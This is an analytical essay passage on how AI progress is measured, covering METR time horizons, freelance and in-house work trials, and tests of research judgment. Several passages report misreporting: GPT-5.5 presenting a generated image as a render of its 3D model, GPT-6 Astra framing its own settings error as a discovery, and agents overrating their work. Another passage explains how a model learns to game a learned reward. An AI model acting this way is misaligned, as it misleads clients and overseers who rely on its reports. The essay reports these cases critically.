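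Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. Having four professionals attempt one 40-hour task would mean paying for 160 hours of work, and some of them might fail. METR's original suite had measured human times for 6 of its 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The January revision had them for only 5 of 31, and METR estimated the rest. So as AI gets closer to doing work that takes experts days, the comparison relies more on estimated human times.

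### How well the estimates hold up

In a March note, METR tested how much its results would change under other reasonable choices. The largest uncertainty came from which tasks happened to be in the suite, and it was often large enough to halve or double a horizon. Other ways of fitting the success curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

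A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Without them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a much larger change than for most models. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most likely, Opus 4.6 was unusually good at that type of task.

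The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by perhaps 25–40%, but METR treats that as a rough guide because the method adds more noise and then extrapolates back to zero noise.

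Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR ignores these attempts, but if a person gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted in November, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. If the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

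The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times, because an error affects the growth rate only if it is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, the true length of every task and every model's horizon would be half of METR's figure, but a horizon that had doubled in four months would still have doubled in four months.

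ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, and the available data can't rule this out. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI progress would look slower than it was. The choice of tasks also matters. The January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's changes did.

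The steady doubling time so far is also consistent with different forecasts. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to the data and found that they described the past equally well but diverged sharply afterwards. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, far more than the factor of two in METR's own checks.

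Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it, using item-response theory, a statistical method that testing companies use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions. They then compared difficulty with human time without assuming a straight-line relationship.

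For most lengths, the relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line, but between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. A task that took a person half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that took two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard method did.

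In the January revision, both GPT-4 versions had horizons of between three and four minutes, within the flat range where extra minutes added little difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was more than three and a half hours. Some of the growth in between came from the flat range, so the early part of the trend exaggerates how much the models had improved. The newest models are well beyond that range, and for the strongest systems the old and new methods give almost the same curves.

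Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They found that METR's published horizons almost exactly follow Nguyen and Fithian's own measure of general ability on these tasks, and they suggest that METR's chart may track that ability better than the human time it is supposed to represent. If so, a steady rise in the chart would still be good evidence of progress, but the claim that a model can do a week of work would need separate support.

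They also warn that the relationship could change again beyond 30 hours, where the old suite ended. Week-long software tasks might be little harder for AI than day-long ones if they consist mostly of day-long steps that a program can check, and horizons could then rise sharply without much new ability. But the week-long tasks might be much harder if they depend on decisions whose effects appear only days later. METR's longer tasks make it possible to test this, if their human times are accurate.

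### What the human times mean for experts

The professionals whom METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They lack prior context on the tasks, so METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. Suppose an engineer who has maintained a company's payment system for years can fix a fault in 10 hours, while a newly hired contractor needs 40. If a model fixes the fault, METR would count it as a 40-hour task, but the company saves only 10 hours of its engineer's time.

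A long time horizon also doesn't show that a model is better than the people METR timed. METR bases each task's length on how long people took when they succeeded, so the calculation leaves out how often they failed. A model that completes half of all 40-hour tasks is well behind professionals who would complete 80% of them, but ahead of professionals who would complete 30%. For now, the time horizon mainly measures how quickly AI is improving. Publishing human and model success rates side by side for each task length would allow a direct comparison with experts.

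METR has mostly measured computing tasks. It found similar exponential trends in some other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In some fields, human time may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR research in which the time people needed for video-understanding tasks had little relation to whether AI could do them. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a wide range of economic tasks. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a model with a one-week software horizon can do legal work that takes a person a week, or even an afternoon.

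Even for programmers, the tasks are cleaner than most of their work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of an automatic scorer. Code can pass every test and still be unusable if nobody else can maintain it. The gap between test results and real work may be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, both at 80% success.

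## Trials on paid and in-house work

Naam compares benchmark results with a newer kind of evidence, in which AI systems attempt work that somebody paid for or needed done. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helps run one such trial on freelance projects, Epoch AI runs one on its own staff's tasks, and OpenAI has published figures from its research teams. In all of them, AI does much worse than its benchmark scores suggest. The gap comes partly from things AI can't yet do and partly from how each trial counts a success.

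### Why test AI on real work

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho argued for this approach in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). By then, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, but AI had changed the economy very little. Ho attributed this gap to how researchers build benchmarks. Tests that must run quickly and repeatedly need tasks with clear instructions and a definite end, and much office work has neither. Hong, Burnham and Bye add in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do. AI companies also sometimes train their models for a particular test.

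The economic argument is the weakest part of this, because companies can take years to adopt a tool that already works. The argument about clean tasks is sound without it. If a client paid for a project, nobody chose it because it would be easy to mark, and its natural pass mark is whether the client would accept the result. But trials on real work are small, slow to grade and hard for outsiders to repeat.

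### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each project has the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the finished work of a paid professional. An AI system gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. No real client receives the AI's work, so the evaluators have to imagine what one would accept.

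When the index launched in October 2025, the best system reached 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. With only 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best rate today is probably higher.

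These rates are far below the win rates on GDPval, although both tests count ties in the AI's favour. In OpenAI's April figures, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, compared with 6.3% here. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. A GDPval task typically produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while a freelance project may require a 3D model or an animated film. The AI often has to make these by operating design software, looking at the screen and clicking. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures. So 15.8% is a poor estimate of how often an AI could write an acceptable contract.

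Success varies a lot between kinds of project, in ways a person wouldn't expect. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled professional does quickly. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were rounded and crude. Its animated advertisement for a tree-care company was smoother than those of older models and matched the voiceover better, but a client still wouldn't accept it as finished.

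GPT-5.5 did something worse when a client asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The pictures should have come from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make a good-looking picture that wasn't based on the model. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until the builder needed measurements.

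A reader of the article by Hong and colleagues cites a breakdown of failures from when the best success rate was still 2.5%. The work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%. Incomplete work is easy to spot and send back, but substandard work is harder to spot because the reviewer has to know what good work in that field looks like.

Better models and a better harness both contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The critic helped because the working agents overrated their own work. Running one of the 2025 models in the July set-up would show how much the harness contributed. Opus 4.8 and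 Fable 5 are easier to compare because both used the same software in the same round. Fable 5's rate was nearly double that of Opus 4.8, but it also had a budget of $150 per project against $50, because it costs more to run.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It first tuned the agent to match the human evaluators' 3.3% acceptance rate on four earlier models, but the agent then accepted far too much of the work by newer models.

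| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The agent still put the models in nearly the right order. But it would have had to open the 3D file and look around inside to catch GPT-5.5's fake picture, and the AI workers lack that same skill. An AI judge can therefore be useful for ranking models even when it is badly wrong about whether any of them is good enough.

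METR's chart relies on the assumption that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer. This holds in METR's tests and on GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index, success stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating a time horizon for the index. Human time seems to predict difficulty fairly well within programming, but much less well across fields as different as music and web design.

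### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In a February trial, Ho used three tasks from Epoch, mostly from his own job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI to do each one, then estimated when AI would have an even chance of succeeding.

| Task | What the AI produced | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with missing features and many wrong predictions | Late 2027 |
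| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | A readable draft with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The article had been through two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments. The AI systems did worst at copying it, which Ho describes as two hours of tedious steps. One system ended up reading the article screenshot by screenshot. Another hovered its cursor over the button that would have sent a garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

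Ho doesn't expect to lose his job by 2029 even if all three estimates are right, because he would spend his time on other tasks once AI can do these. For example, if Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, they would contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He warns that people who reduce a job to a few tasks and predict when AI will do them will usually expect the job to disappear sooner than it will.

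Epoch later expanded the trial into a regular test, with tasks such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. Its graders mark each result by hand against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

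They don't take this to mean that the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models could propose promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs never reached an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Anyone who read only the conclusions would have been misled, and finding the mistake required a person who knew to check the settings.

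Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now automates part of the step in its daily work. This is the clearest case in the trial of AI taking over from an expert. It also makes any trend in the scores harder to interpret, because if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

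By the November round, Hong was testing six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect from a contractor when they analysed a data center. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it less likely that AI will soon do the checking as well.

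The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models nearly tie on Epoch's index, which combines their results on many benchmarks. An overall score can hide large differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found this with the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra led overall, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. Being good at mathematics raises a model's index score but does little to improve its graphic design. Epoch's test is also small, so a few requirements on a few tasks could account for some of the 17-point gap. Still, the index would have been almost no help to an employer choosing between the two newer models.

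### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Epoch chose the tasks for its test, whereas OpenAI studied its researchers' ordinary work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agent finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of task length. METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons if each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale stands in for its task lengths.

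| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, calculated from these rates | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon, calculated from these rates | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks. The 50% figure is fairly reliable because it lies close to the measured rates, but the 80% figure is not, because small changes in those rates shift it a lot. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10.

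The kind of task mattered even more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded humans are still central to AI development.

The people who use these same agents value them highly. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but an agent that fails on most long tasks can still save a lot of work, as long as somebody is there to deal with the failures.

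Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, similarly finds no significant speed-up of the company's AI research and development from start to finish, but it does find that AI is automating some parts while people remain involved.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam used the in-house data from both companies to test what METR's chart seems to predict. He converted models' scores on Epoch's index into the time horizons METR would be expected to find, then compared these with the horizons that the same companies' models achieved in-house. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast AI progress, was off by factors of 111 and 114.

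A second comparison uses the strongest AI available on September 1. The conversion gives it a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI result is close to the 16 minutes calculated above, so Naam's reading of the OpenAI data looks reasonable, though any 80% figure is uncertain.

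The larger benchmark figure, 26.7 hours, is harder to accept. If METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown to about 6.7 hours by September. If Naam's first comparison used the same 12 minutes, its factor of 33 corresponds to 6.6 hours, which fits METR's trend almost exactly. The 26.7 hours is four times as long, so the conversion from Epoch's index probably accounts for much of the factors of 133 and 177.

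The gap is also wider because Naam used 80% rather than 50%. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is a 50% figure, as METR's headline numbers usually are, it is around 18 times the in-house horizon of 2 hours 10 minutes, which is still far too large a difference for rounding to explain.

Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure. Epoch's November results support this objection, since two models with almost the same index score were 17 points apart on real work. Any horizon Naam derives from the index could therefore be wrong by a wide margin for a particular model.

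Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that data from those two companies understates what the best AI can do. Anthropic's models led both the Remote Labor Index in July and Epoch's test in November. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR examined internal data from Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were speeding up AI progress, but Anthropic had the strongest evidence removed from the published version. Until Anthropic releases its figures, outsiders cannot tell whether its in-house horizon is 20 minutes or several hours.

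The last objection is that some tasks are impossible for anyone, because many research ideas don't work. This may matter most at the 80% success level. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others. METR's tasks are different because METR repairs or removes faulty ones. Recording how often OpenAI's researchers fail at the same kinds of task would show how much of the gap impossible tasks explain.

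### What could explain the gap

The best evidence concerns how strictly people judge the work. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators accepted projects at less than half the AI judge's rate, even though both assessed the same projects by the same models, with the task and context unchanged.

A stricter standard can change the results even when the judges are equally competent. GDPval only requires work to be at least as good as somebody else's, while Epoch requires it to meet every item on a list. The table below shows how often a model would meet all 20 requirements on a list if it had the same independent chance of meeting each one.

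| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In practice a model's faults cluster in certain tasks, so it would complete more lists than this. But the share of acceptable work should still stay close to zero while quality improves steadily, then rise quickly near the end. A low automation rate is therefore weak evidence that experts will be needed for a long time, and a sudden jump in the rate wouldn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up.

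Missing context is a common explanation for AI's failures, and it can mean either that the AI never received the information or that it received it but failed to find it. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, tests the second problem. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the tasks belong to projects with thousands of source files, such as emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data exports. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half. Giving a model the whole company archive therefore doesn't solve the problem.

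Missing information can't explain much of the failure on the Remote Labor Index either, because the AI gets the client's brief and files. It might explain more of the failure at OpenAI, where researchers know things about their projects that nobody has written down, but it's impossible to tell how much from the success rates.

Vague goals are clearly part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. But OpenAI's agents did badly at writing code to run its models, even though engineers can measure whether such code is correct and how fast it runs. The difficulty of those tasks may come from the size of the existing software or the skill required, rather than from unclear goals.

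OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate the improvement in the models. If researchers assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, the figures understate progress. Researchers might also learn what agents are bad at and keep that work for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are. We can't tell from the published rates which effect is stronger.

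OpenAI could run an experiment to test whether its agents fail because they lack context or because they lack ability. It could draw tasks at random from all its researchers' work, including tasks they would normally keep, and give each one to both an agent and a newly hired engineer. The random draw would remove the effect of people choosing what to delegate. Like the agent, the new engineer would lack background knowledge, so if both failed where an experienced researcher succeeded, missing context would be the likely cause. If the engineer succeeded and the agent didn't, the cause would be the agent's ability.

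## Tests of judgment, where success is hard to check

A common argument against the forecast is that AI models improve fastest at tasks a program can check, such as writing code that comes with tests, because AI companies train them on such tasks. On this view, experts will still be needed wherever the result depends on judgment, as in choosing a research direction.

### How an automatic check trains a model

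In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and gets a reward for each success. Training then makes whatever led to a reward more likely. For a programming problem, the reward can come from running tests on the code. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, as long as some of its attempts succeed.

Training a model this way takes a great many rewards. Suppose a company has a model attempt 1,000 problems 16 times each. A program that checks one attempt per second would check all 16,000 in under four and a half hours. An expert who needs an hour per attempt, roughly what GDPval's graders needed for a comparison, would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A research direction is harder still to reward, because the company might wait a year for a single result, and a good idea can fail through bad luck. No later event settles whether someone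 judged a philosophical argument correctly.

Companies can get around this by training a second model to predict experts' ratings and using its predictions as the reward. That is cheap, but the first model then learns to produce whatever the second one rates highly. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as many projects as people did, so using its decisions as the reward would reinforce a lot of work that clients don't want.

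### Worse, or improving more slowly?

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, says the argument confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it. The difference matters for timelines. Suppose AI needs four more doublings of some checkable skill to match experts, and each takes four months, so it matches them in 16 months. A judgment skill that starts two doublings further behind but improves at the same rate would take 24 months. One that starts level with the checkable skill but doubles every 14 months would take 56 months.

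There is good evidence that AI is currently worse at judgment than at work that is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that, when progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on problems that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

There is less evidence that judgment is improving more slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check. Progress had not sped up on another test, WeirdML V2, which requires models to work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that skill. Progress may therefore depend on what companies choose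 to train for as well as on what they can check.

Todd thinks AI's harder-to-check skills are only a couple of years behind its easily checked ones. In Todd's view, checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and some of what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to others. Todd cites a test of legal work from Harvey, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. That is fast progress, although the two figures appear to come from different versions of the test. Todd also notes that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that these bring in about 10% of revenue. People do buy these books, but on average each earns less than half as much as other books.

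Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. If Todd is right, scores on these tasks should follow roughly the same path as scores on other tasks, a few years later, whereas they should fall further behind with each new model if the argument from automatic checking is right about growth.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks as well as longer timed ones. Its full title includes the claim that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored them.

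The two press accounts of the result differ slightly. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful, while Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Faisal's version is a weaker criticism, since a design can contain a useful idea and still need too much work. It also fits better with METR's own ratings. Both accounts quote METR as rating performance a year ago "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If the bar meant "ready to use", a model just above it should have produced at least one usable design, so METR probably set the bar somewhat lower.

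METR's staff are well placed to grade this task because designing evaluations is their job and they would have to use the results. But how much a score of zero means depends on how many designs they saw. If they saw ten, the true rate of usable designs could be as high as 26%. If they saw 100, the rate is unlikely to exceed 3%. Neither account gives the number of designs, or how often staff would accept a colleague's design under the same conditions, though METR's researchers presumably discard many of their own ideas too.

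In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task very probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used in September in one of five tasks to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Cooper and colleagues describe the dataset in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), it contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them written by people. A reference human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including its overall quality, how central its point is to the position and how strongly that point counts against the position.

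A model rates the same critiques, and its error is a weighted sum of the differences (Δ) between its ratings and the reference rater's:

error = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the reference rater scored a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with half the weight. Suppose the rater gives a clear critique 0.8 overall, 0.9 for centrality, 0.7 for strength and 0.9 for correctness. A model gives it 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 in the same order, and agrees with the rater on everything else. The model's error is 0.15 + 0.036 + 0.02, or about 0.21. An error of zero would mean perfect agreement with the rater, while an error of 0.5 on every critique would be very poor.

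Once the human ratings exist, LMCA can be scored automatically, but the score measures agreement with a person. A model that noticed a real flaw the rater had missed would lose points for it. Todd reports steady, rapid improvement on LMCA over three years and projects that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. That would be strong evidence that AI can learn to predict careful people's judgments, but weaker evidence that it can improve on them.

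### TasteVal, where judgment ends in a score

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, tests the last two. The model or expert under test describes an experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes the code, runs it and reports back, so being a better programmer gives no advantage. The agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

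Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. The goal is to select, from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, the pages that will train the best small language model. Two of the languages, Basque and Zulu, have very little text. A researcher with good taste might test early on whether repeating the few Zulu pages helps or harms the result.

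The main measure is how much computing experts and models each need to reach the same score. If the best expert attempt on a task used 40 hours of computing to reach its final score and a model reached that score after 20, the model was twice as efficient.

| Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of Claude Opus 5.5 relative to the best expert attempts | 2.3 times | 1.15–4.37 |
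| Efficiency of Claude Fable 5.1 relative to the same attempts | 1.7 times | 0.76–3.81 |
| Doubling time of efficiency, 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months | 6.6–54 |
| Doubling time of efficiency since December 2025 | 3 months | 1.7–5.0 |
| Doubling time of the final score, whole period | 14.6 months | 8.4–29.8 |

Both models refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving it out for everyone hardly changed their results. Opus 5.5 was ahead of the best expert attempts even at the bottom of its range. The exact figure of 2.3 is less certain, because results on individual tasks often differed by factors of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's number, though the recent trend covers only about three doublings. Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

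Efficiency has doubled about five times as fast as the final score. This can happen because early experiments usually bring large gains and later ones small gains. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but its final score after 40 hours is 1.1, only 10% higher. Efficiency matters more to a company that wants the same results sooner, and the final score to one that wants better results than its experts can produce.

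The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Epoch AI's staff saw a similar weakness when GPT-6 Astra presented a faulty setting as a discovery.

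Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by using an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None had a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 92% of the experts' submissions used standard recipes or combined known methods, and the other 8% modified a known method. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that experts are more inventive than the models, although forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

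### How Opus 5.5 can do well on one test and poorly on the other

On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 beat experts at designing experiments, but it only just passed METR's bar for designing evaluations. These results are compatible because the tests reward different things. TasteVal gives the model a problem and scores the result numerically. While working, the model can usually get a score on practice data within ten minutes of finishing a submission. METR's staff asked for an evaluation they would want to use, so the model also had to choose a worthwhile question, and it had no score to help it notice when it had gone wrong.

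*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing and interpreting experiments). TasteVal covers only tactical taste, so a model could score well on it and still choose unimportant problems.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran an extra experiment that helps separate these explanations. On four tasks, they withheld the practice data and the scoring rule and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The experts could see the score when they worked, so this comparison is unfair to the models.

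Losing about half its efficiency sets a model back by one doubling, or roughly three months at the recent pace. If that estimate is right, the lack of a visible score can't by itself explain a gap of several years. Both models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so the experiment doesn't suggest that progress is slower without a visible score. But the experiment involved only two models and four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The tasks also still had a score, even though it was hidden, while a question such as whether an evaluation is worth running has none.

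Todd uses TasteVal as evidence that AI is improving at tasks where success is hard to check. The main results don't support this, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check. Someone who accepts the argument from automatic checking would have expected rapid progress on those tasks. The small experiment with the hidden score is better evidence for Todd's view and is worth repeating with more models.

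METR could test whether choosing the question is the hard part for models. Its staff could pick a question, ask models only to design an evaluation that answers it, and compare the scores with those of the models' own proposals. If staff started accepting the designs, the models' main weakness would be judging which questions are worth asking.

### When the graders disagree

Measuring any trend in judgment also depends on whether experts share a standard. In another test, *TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton built at Anthropic, models did worse than human researchers at picking the better of two AI safety research proposals. But the researchers who supplied the answers agreed no better than chance until they had discussed the proposals and revised their scores, a step the models didn't get. Discussion can improve judgment, but it can also pull people towards whoever argues most confidently.

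Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the final answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, so a model that scores 70% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 79%, which would make it anything from clearly worse than a researcher to slightly better. A score of 90% would also be hard to interpret, because the model could have better judgment than most researchers or be good at guessing what this particular group decided.

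More comparisons would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't make the experts agree. Researchers also can't calculate a doubling time from METR ratings such as "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Faisal quotes, that tasks that rely heavily on judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

A blind comparison would still give a usable answer. METR could mix models' evaluation designs with its researchers' own, have staff score them all, and report the share accepted from each group. Including some of last year's designs each time would show whether the graders had become stricter. If staff accepted the models' designs as often as their colleagues', the gap would have closed for this task. The evidence would be even more convincing if METR then ran several of the models' evaluations and learned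 something from them, though that would take months longer.

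## Studies of experts working with AI in medicine, law, mathematics and science

METR's staff judged finished AI work, and TasteVal compared models with experts who designed their experiments without AI. Neither test measures what an expert adds to an AI. To measure that, a study has to compare experts alone, experts with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. If the AI does best alone, the experts' supervision makes the work worse, though there may be other reasons to keep it.

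### Doctors with and without AI

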